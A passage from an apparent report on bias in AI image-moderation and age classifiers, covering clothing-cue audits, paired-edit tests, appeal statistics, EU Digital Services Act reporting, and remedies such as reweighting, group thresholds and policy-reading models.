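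The researchers also checked whether edits predict behaviour on real photographs. They measured how much each of nine models relied on words pasted into pictures, then compared this with the model's mistakes on photos of objects with misleading handwritten stickers. The rank correlation was 0.93, so paired edits can reveal more than a reaction to editing software, at least for this cue.

### An audit of inserted people and their clothes

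*GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026), one of the most careful published audits of clothing as a cue, tested seven models that guess where in the world a photo was taken. The person pictured should be irrelevant to this task. The audit used 329 photos with known coordinates, 47 from each of seven parts of the world, and excluded any with a person in the foreground.

An image editor then made 28 versions of each photo by adding an adult, covering every combination of seven racial categories, two genders and two clothing conditions. The instructions either did not mention clothes or specified an outfit stereotypically associated with the person's racial category. Another model checked the pictures for faults such as duplicated limbs, and the software redrew those that failed.

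GeoCLIP, a model built on CLIP, placed 81.9% of the original photos within 2,500 km of the correct location, but only 55.3% of the edited ones. Part of that loss occurs because any person in the foreground, whoever they are, hides some of the scene. To measure this, Niccoli and colleagues blacked out the person in each edited picture and the same area of the original. Accuracy was then 72.7% for the edited pictures and 73.4% for the originals, so the editor's changes to the background had little effect. They estimated the role of the face by blurring it.

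| Source of the loss | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person hides part of the scene | 8.5 |
| The editor alters the background | 0.7 |
| The person's face | 8.4 |
| Clothes, body and other features apart from the face | 9.0 |
| Total | 26.6 |

Specifying an outfit reduced GeoCLIP's accuracy further for most groups, by 15.5 percentage points for Black people, 10.6 for East Asian people and 9.0 for Southeast Asian people, but only 1.6 for White people. For Middle Eastern people, accuracy rose by 0.4 points.

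These clothing figures are less certain than the overall result. The editor redrew the person for each picture without keeping their size or position fixed, so some outfits may have come with a different pose or hidden more of the scene. It may also have drawn traditional clothes when the instructions didn't mention any, which would make the measured effect too small. The thousands of edited pictures come from only 329 scenes, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated photos.

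The inserted person affected GeoCLIP's guess more when the scene contained less evidence of location. Among photos that GeoCLIP had originally placed in the correct region, adding a person led it to choose the wrong region 33.2% of the time if the scene had no landmark and 26.0% if it had one. Heat maps also showed more weight on the person when there was no landmark. If age classifiers behave similarly, clothes will affect them most when the face is hidden.

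The audit shows that a model can extract information about clothing from CLIP's embeddings and give it too much weight. Many safety classifiers use the same kind of embedding, but a classifier trained to detect minors or nudity might use the clothing information differently or not at all.

### Other tests of clothes and backgrounds

Kolli and colleagues changed one feature at a time in pictures of 500 computer-generated people and asked six models to choose between paired words such as "honest" and "fraudulent". Clothes had the largest effect. However, the pictures that tested clothes showed the whole body, while the originals showed only the head and shoulders, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the clothes from that of the framing.

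Comparing two outfits removes the effect of framing, because both pictures show the whole body. For young people, streetwear lowered the share of favourable answers by 6.7 percentage points from the original picture and smart casual clothes raised it by 8.2, a difference of about 15 points between the outfits. The models were judging character, though, not deciding whether to block anything.

In the Guardian's test, a man's "raciness" score rose when he put on a bra. He changed his clothes and posed again, so the pictures had no editing faults. A tester could do the same by photographing a few dozen adult volunteers in a university uniform and in a T-shirt, though this would cost more per picture than using software. Pose and lighting would still vary slightly, and taking several shots of each outfit would show how much those differences affect the score.

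Testers can also hold the clothes constant and change the person. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) instructs its image editor to change only the face and keep the clothes, pose and background. Combining the two designs would show whether a uniform affects the classifier's output in the same way for people of different apparent ethnicity.

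Testers should report flips for each setting, because an average can hide a serious weakness. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes moving seals from 44 photos into 15 new settings. The detector lost the seal in 42 of the 660 pictures, or 6.4%, but it lost 31.8% of the seals placed on beaches and virtually none of those placed in offices and cities. An age classifier could similarly be unaffected by most rooms but strongly affected by a classroom.

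### What a low share of flips leaves open

A classifier that never flags anything would pass every test described so far, because its decision never changes. Testers also need pairs in which the decision should change. Helbling and colleagues edited unsafe pictures to remove whatever broke a written policy, then gave models the policy and both versions. No model classified more than 76% of the pictures correctly, and the most common mistake was to call both versions safe. GPT-4o caught only 39% of the unsafe pictures, which is partly why it would probably do well on a test of whether it ignores uniforms.

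Making a classifier ignore one cue may also leave the gap in error rates between groups unchanged. Jung and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise blond hair and measured how often changing a person's apparent sex changed the answer. They also measured the largest difference in error rates between women and men with the same actual hair colour.

| Training method | Pairs that flip | Largest gap between the sexes |
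|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
| Training that penalises different answers within a pair | 2.5% | 51.0 points |

Flips fell by three-quarters, but the gap grew slightly. Jung and colleagues explain that some features, such as hair length, are correlated with sex but stay the same when an editor changes a beard or a jawline. A classifier can stop using the edited features and still rely on hair length. Similarly, a classifier that has learned to ignore school uniforms could still flag students because of their classrooms. A paired test therefore can't replace comparing group error rates on ordinary pictures.

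### Why misses are harder to measure

A tester can count false positives using harmless pictures, which are easy to find, but counting misses requires material that breaks the rule. Researchers can't freely collect child sexual abuse material, because possessing it is generally a crime, so they depend on police officers or other authorised staff to run the tests. Legal material raises ethical problems too, which is partly why Leu and colleagues left out sexual images.

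Out of caution, researchers also leave minors out of tests that could lawfully include them. Malik and colleagues excluded people aged 0 to 19 on ethical grounds, and Niccoli and colleagues used no faces under 20. Those choices are reasonable for their purposes, but every picture an under-18 classifier misses shows a minor, so a test without minors can't measure its misses. Researchers can use ordinary photos of children, with permission, to measure how often the classifier underestimates the chance that someone is a minor. The results may not apply to abusive images, which may have different poses, lighting and settings.

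A platform could look for violations its classifier missed by having reviewers check a random sample of unflagged posts, but this takes a lot of work when violations are rare. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged posts breaks a rule, reviewers would have to read 100,000 posts to find about 100 violations. Spread evenly over 24 languages, that would be about four per language, too few to compare any two languages.

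Comparing groups adds another source of error, because annotators usually guess sex, ethnicity or skin tone from appearance. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of violations involving group A and 5% of those involving group B. If the groups are the same size and annotators assign 15% of each to the other group, the measured rates will be 17.75% and 7.25%, a gap of 10.5 points instead of the true 15.

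Annotators' guesses may also depend on the cue being tested. If annotators label women "Muslim" only when they wear headscarves, the results for "Muslim women" will cover only women who wear them.

### Appeals count the people who complain

Platforms often treat successful appeals as a measure of error. In an invented example, automated removals are equally accurate in languages A and B, and every appeal concerns a post that the platform should have left up. Speakers of language B appeal less often, perhaps because the form is badly translated.

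| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Appeals | 300 | 50 |
| Posts restored | 240 | 40 |
| Restored posts as a share of removals | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Restored posts as a share of appeals | 80% | 80% |

The system looks six times as accurate in language B when judged by the share of removed posts that are later restored. The share of appeals that succeed is the same in both languages, but it suggests an error rate of 80%. Neither measure comes close to the true error rate of 10%, which reviewers could estimate by rechecking a random sample of removals without knowing who had appealed.

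Appeals also miss rule errors, such as the removal of the Himba photo, because reviewers apply the same written ban as the classifier. Abusive pictures that no one detects or reports don't appear in the figures.

### What the Digital Services Act makes platforms report

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires most services to publish a report on their moderation once a year, and the largest ones twice a year. According to the European Commission, these reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Article 42 of the Act also requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy indicators by each official language of the member states.

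Companies at first reported in their own ways, which made the reports hard to compare, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025). Standard templates have applied since July 2025. The largest platforms' first reports in the new format cover the second half of 2025, as set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). They were due in late February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

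A common template does not guarantee comparable data. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the quality of the data that the EU's eight largest social media platforms published after the change, and its title describes the harmonisation as "disarranged". Error rates are particularly hard to compare unless each platform explains how it found the errors. In the example above, a platform could report an error rate of 2.4%, 10% or 80% for the same system in language A, and none of those figures would include missed violations.

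Breaking the figures down by language could expose a weak Hungarian or Maltese text classifier. It is less useful for pictures, since a photo of a student in uniform has no language, and the Act doesn't require results by sex, skin tone or ethnicity. OpenAI's system cards also omit those results. Arabic is not an official language of any EU country, so a platform could fully meet the language requirement without revealing whether it still wrongly removes more posts in Arabic than in other languages.

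## Remedies and their limits

When an audit finds that a classifier wrongly flags one group more often than others, the developer can change the training data, the model or the threshold, or give people a way to correct mistakes. Several of these remedies work only if the system identifies who belongs to the group.

### Filtering and reweighting

OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company set its filter to miss as few of these pictures as possible, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the data, and most of what it removed broke no rule.

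The filter used only the pictures, but each picture had a caption, so OpenAI could count words before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. Generated pictures also changed. For the prompt "a ceo", a test model trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, while one trained on filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often and that the filter was also biased.

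To correct the imbalance, OpenAI made some of the remaining pictures count more in training. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. OpenAI did not have to choose the groups by hand, because it trained a small classifier to estimate the probability *q* that a picture came from the unfiltered collection and not the filtered one:

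weight = *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

A picture with a *q* of 0.8 counts four times. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original values.

Reweighting can't restore a type of picture that the filter removed completely. If the filter had removed every picture of a woman in a sari with a bare midriff, giving more weight to pictures of women in suits would restore the frequency of "woman" but not the pictures of saris. Reweighting also doesn't correct the filter's mistakes, so it would not help a user whose picture the same filter blocked.

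For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that this change reduced the model's bias against generating images of women, but gives no figure.

The card gives figures for better labels. OpenAI first trained a classifier for "racy" pictures on labels based mainly on whether the prompt looked unsafe, although an unsafe prompt can produce a harmless picture. It then tuned the training settings and corrected many of the labels.

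| | Harmless pictures wrongly flagged | Racy pictures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 22.3% | 88.9% |
| After tuning | 16.9% | 87.6% |
| After tuning and correcting labels | 9.6% | 87.4% |

False positives fell by more than half and the classifier caught almost as many racy pictures as before, so a developer with bad labels can sometimes reduce one error without increasing the other much. But OpenAI did not report the results for women and men separately. It also corrected the labels with scores from a Microsoft image service, and the Guardian had found that Microsoft's "raciness" score for a man jumped when he put on a bra. If the version OpenAI used had the same fault, the new classifier could have learned it from the corrected labels. OpenAI checked 1,024 pictures by hand to choose a cut-off for the scores, but a cut-off can't fix a score that is too high for one group.

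Adding data works best when it fills a known gap. Kim and colleagues nearly eliminated their classifier's extra errors on dialect by making dialect examples 1% of its training data. Wang and colleagues used a hundred times as many general web pictures, but the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes hardly changed. A developer still has to know which group the data lacks, and someone has to collect and label the examples.

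### Training a classifier to ignore a cue

Reweighting can also make a cue useless. In the invented country A, 600 of 2,000 minors and 80 of 8,000 adults appear in uniform. If each adult in uniform counts 30 times and each other adult about 0.7 times, 30% of both age groups appear in uniform, and the uniform no longer helps predict age. But 80 pictures now count as 2,400, so if most of those adults were nurses in hospitals, the classifier might learn to associate hospitals with adults.

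The larger drawback is that the classifier loses information where the cue is valid. The table gives errors per 10,000 people in the three invented countries when a uniform is the only evidence. A missed minor and a wrongly flagged adult each count as one error.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone in uniform | 1,480 | 2,200 | 2,020 |
| Ignore uniforms and flag nobody | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

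Ignoring uniforms prevents 200 errors in country B and 20 in C but adds 520 in A. If missing a minor counts at least one and a half times as much as refusing an adult, then in all three countries ignoring uniforms does more harm than using them as a cue.

The loss is much smaller when the picture contains better evidence, so a nudity filter should lose little by being trained to ignore femininity. But such training may not remove the unfairness that prompted it, as Jung and colleagues found when they made a classifier respond less to apparent sex.

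### Separate thresholds

A developer can instead keep the score and change the threshold for some people. In the example of the two invented groups, the algorithm overestimates ages by an average of one year in the first and three years in the second. With a threshold of 25 for the first group and 27 for the second, 1.0% of 17-year-olds pass and 16% of 27-year-olds need a second check in both groups. The rates match because each group's average overestimate is the same at every age. If the estimates for one group were also more scattered, no thresholds could equalise both errors.

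To set thresholds by group, the service has to know which group each person belongs to. It could ask, but people can refuse or lie. It could infer ethnicity from the face, but that adds another classifier with its own errors. If that classifier put 15% of the second group in the first, about 1.6% of the second group's 17-year-olds would pass instead of 1.0%. The service could use country instead, which is easier to find out, but a Thai student in London would get the British threshold.

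Separate thresholds for different groups may also be unlawful. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores in employment tests on the basis of race, religion or sex. That provision does not cover image filters, but a service that openly demanded stronger proof of age from one ethnic group could face similar objections under other laws. EU data protection law restricts processing data that reveals ethnic origin or religion, so guessing a person's group could itself be a legal problem. Thresholds that vary by country are probably easier to defend, since age limits already differ between countries.

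A developer with a lawful way to set separate thresholds must still decide what to equalise. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an identity that links the possible choices:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, *p* is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is precision. The identity follows from counting. Out of *N* pictures, *pN* show a minor, and the classifier flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of those. For each correct flag there are on average (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which at a precision of 0.8 is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* pictures without a minor gives the false positive rate.

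The table applies this to two countries with different shares of minors. The classifier misses 20% of minors in both.

| | 20% are minors | 10% are minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minors flagged, per 10,000 pictures | 1,600 | 800 |
| Adults wrongly flagged if precision is 80% | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 200 of 9,000 (2.2%) |
| Precision if 5% of adults are wrongly flagged | 80% | 64% |

If the classifier is equally precise in both countries, an adult in the first is more than twice as likely to get a wrongful refusal. If its error rates are equal instead, a larger share of its flags are wrong in the second country. When base rates differ, a classifier can have both equal precision and equal error rates only if it never flags anyone wrongly.

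Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The score had about the same precision for both groups at most cut-offs, as its defenders had found, but it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk much more often, as critics had found.

For a refused edit, equal false positive rates seem the better aim, because they give every adult the same chance of a wrongful refusal. Precision matters more for a report to the police, since investigators need to know how likely an accusation is to be false. In either case, the base rate has to be right. If annotators mistake a dialect for abuse, the measured base rate for its speakers will be too high, and a gap between groups caused by bad labels will look mathematically unavoidable.

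### Reviewers with local knowledge

Platforms can also use thresholds to send uncertain cases to human reviewers. The Oversight Board's proposal for customary nudity would also include hashtags, location tags, jewellery and feathers among the signals for sending a picture to specialists, so one set of cues would correct mistakes made with another.

The people most likely to be missed are those who see no need to explain their own customs. Both Himba posts named the Himba in the caption. A visitor describing an unfamiliar custom is probably more likely to name the group than a Himba woman sharing a family photo. She may not be wearing body paint or ceremonial jewellery in the photo either. Suppose visitors post 600 pictures of customary toplessness and community members post 400, and that 80% of the visitors' pictures and 30% of the community's contain a signal. The signal would then be missing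 from 280 of the community's pictures and 120 of the visitors'.

| | Visitors | Community members |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures posted | 600 | 400 |
| Reach a specialist | 480 | 120 |
| Never reach a specialist | 120 | 280 |

If the specialists were always right and the ordinary reviewers removed everything else, visitors would lose 20% of their pictures and the community would lose 70% of the pictures of its own members. The signals can also mislead in the other direction, because music festival-goers may wear feathers and body paint, and anyone can add a hashtag to pornography.

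A random sample of removed pictures from the region, sent to the same specialists, would show what the signals miss, but it would take up the time of people who are already scarce. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a moderation practitioner explains that rules written for use at scale become more abstract, "and then you start to miss local context". More local reviewers would help, but the company has to pay them, and two reviewers from the same country may still disagree.

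### Models that read the policy

Some newer moderation systems use general-purpose models that are given the written rules and judge whether a post breaks them. OpenAI uses a similar model to check images. This method helps when a rule changes, as Meta's rule on *shaheed* did, because the model can apply the new text immediately, without new training examples.

Foundation models can find many more violations than older systems. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave several models Bluesky's policy (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*). On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Gemini found 67% of the violations, and 55% of its flags were correct. Bluesky's system found only 12%, but all its flags were correct. These figures are rough because only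 about 25 of the random posts broke the rules.

The improvement came from less under-blocking, while over-blocking increased. Clear rules still reduced unnecessary flags. The models flagged roughly half as many posts when they were given detailed instructions and exceptions along with the list of categories. Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether errors varied between groups of users.

Studies of cultural errors have found smaller and less consistent benefits. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested models on 300 posts containing slurs, which members of the targeted communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. Adding definitions of the two uses improved the results of some models, including GPT-4o, but worsened those of Llama 3. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been correct for about 59% of the posts, and only two systems did better, both when given the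 definitions. Agreement with the community's labels was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black people. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, improved the most. Adding a sentence to its policy that allowed reclaimed language raised its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Because the gap between the averages grew by 0.07, Chance and Chang are slightly too harsh in calling this a uniform drop that did not help the model tell the uses apart. However, the amended policy would also let more derogatory uses through.

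The language of the policy matters too. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with questions written by experts in six African countries, on topics such as a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them. GPT-5 turned each question into rules for a chatbot, and other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules. The researchers then machine-translated the material into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

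| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (fixed categories) | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| PolyGuard (fixed categories) | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, small (reads the rules) | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, large (reads the rules) | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general-purpose) | 98 | 83 | 81 |

In English, models that could apply the supplied rules did much better than models with fixed categories, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the fixed categories may not cover those rules. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI, did worse when the rules were in the same African language as the conversation than when they were in English. A community that wrote its own rules in its own language could therefore get worse enforcement than one that accepted rules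 in English. Translation mistakes may explain some of the loss, because native speakers checked only small samples in four of the ten languages.

Local knowledge can help a model, but only if it concerns the right culture. Jang and colleagues asked a model to score culture-specific harm in prompts based on East Asian examples. Its average score was 7.45 out of 10 with no regional information, 7.67 with information about East Asia, and 7.16 with information about Europe. A service would therefore have to work out which culture a picture comes from before choosing what to tell the model, as it would with separate thresholds. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes a system that retrieves passages for the model from texts gathered from minority communities, so its advice can cover only what those texts contain.

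A model can also have the right rule but fail to recognise what is in the picture. An exception for university uniforms is little help if the model can't tell them from school uniforms. *NormViz* (2026) reports that models judged whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country more accurately when they also received a description of the image. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test with 93 rules drawn from public platform policies, models could often find some of the relevant evidence but failed to combine it into a justified decision.

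Basing the policy on local laws doesn't settle the cultural questions. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted safety rules from official documents in 13 jurisdictions and used them to build tests in each local language. Five language models labelled the examples, and the researchers discarded any on which fewer than four agreed. This makes the labels more consistent but probably removes many of the cases on which cultures differ. Laws, like a platform's rules, can also ignore a minority's customs.

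The evidence so far supports using these models to apply detailed rules that can be changed quickly, but the evidence that they reduce cultural errors is much weaker. A more direct test would show a model pictures of customary dress with and without a written exception for it, and include pornography that imitates the same dress to check that the exception doesn't let it through.

### Appeals and identity checks

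Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but the people a classifier misjudges have to do the work of appealing. Appeals can also create a gap in error rates that were equal before. In the earlier example of two languages with equally accurate removals, 760 wrongful removals remained in one language after appeals and 960 in the other.

The Oversight Board suggested that Meta create culturally appropriate ways for Indigenous people to appeal removals or ask Meta to take down pictures that misrepresent them. It also proposed letting communities report mistakes through Meta's Trusted Partners programme. This could bring in knowledge that ordinary reviewers lack and would help people who object to a picture that a stranger posted. It would still depend on someone noticing the mistake and on the community having the time and contacts to pursue it.

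Identity checks divide the burden just as unevenly. With a threshold of 25 for both invented groups, 160 of every 1,000 27-year-olds in one group would have to prove their age, compared with 48 in the other. If a tenth of those asked in each group had no acceptable document, the service would shut out 16 adults in the first group and about 5 in the second. The rest would get in after giving a company a document or selfie that most adults their age didn't have to provide.

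An identity check would be more intrusive for a person in a picture. An image tool could not rely on the user's passport, because the user might have uploaded a photo of someone else's child. It would have to match an identity document to the pictured face, and either repeat the check for every photo or store data that lets it recognise the person again.

A company can take on some of this work by applying the result of one successful appeal to similar cases. After the Board's ruling on the Himba posts, Meta promised to act on identical content in the same context where that was technically and operationally possible. This would spare other people who shared the tourist's photo from having to appeal, but a Himba woman who posted a different picture of herself would still have to.
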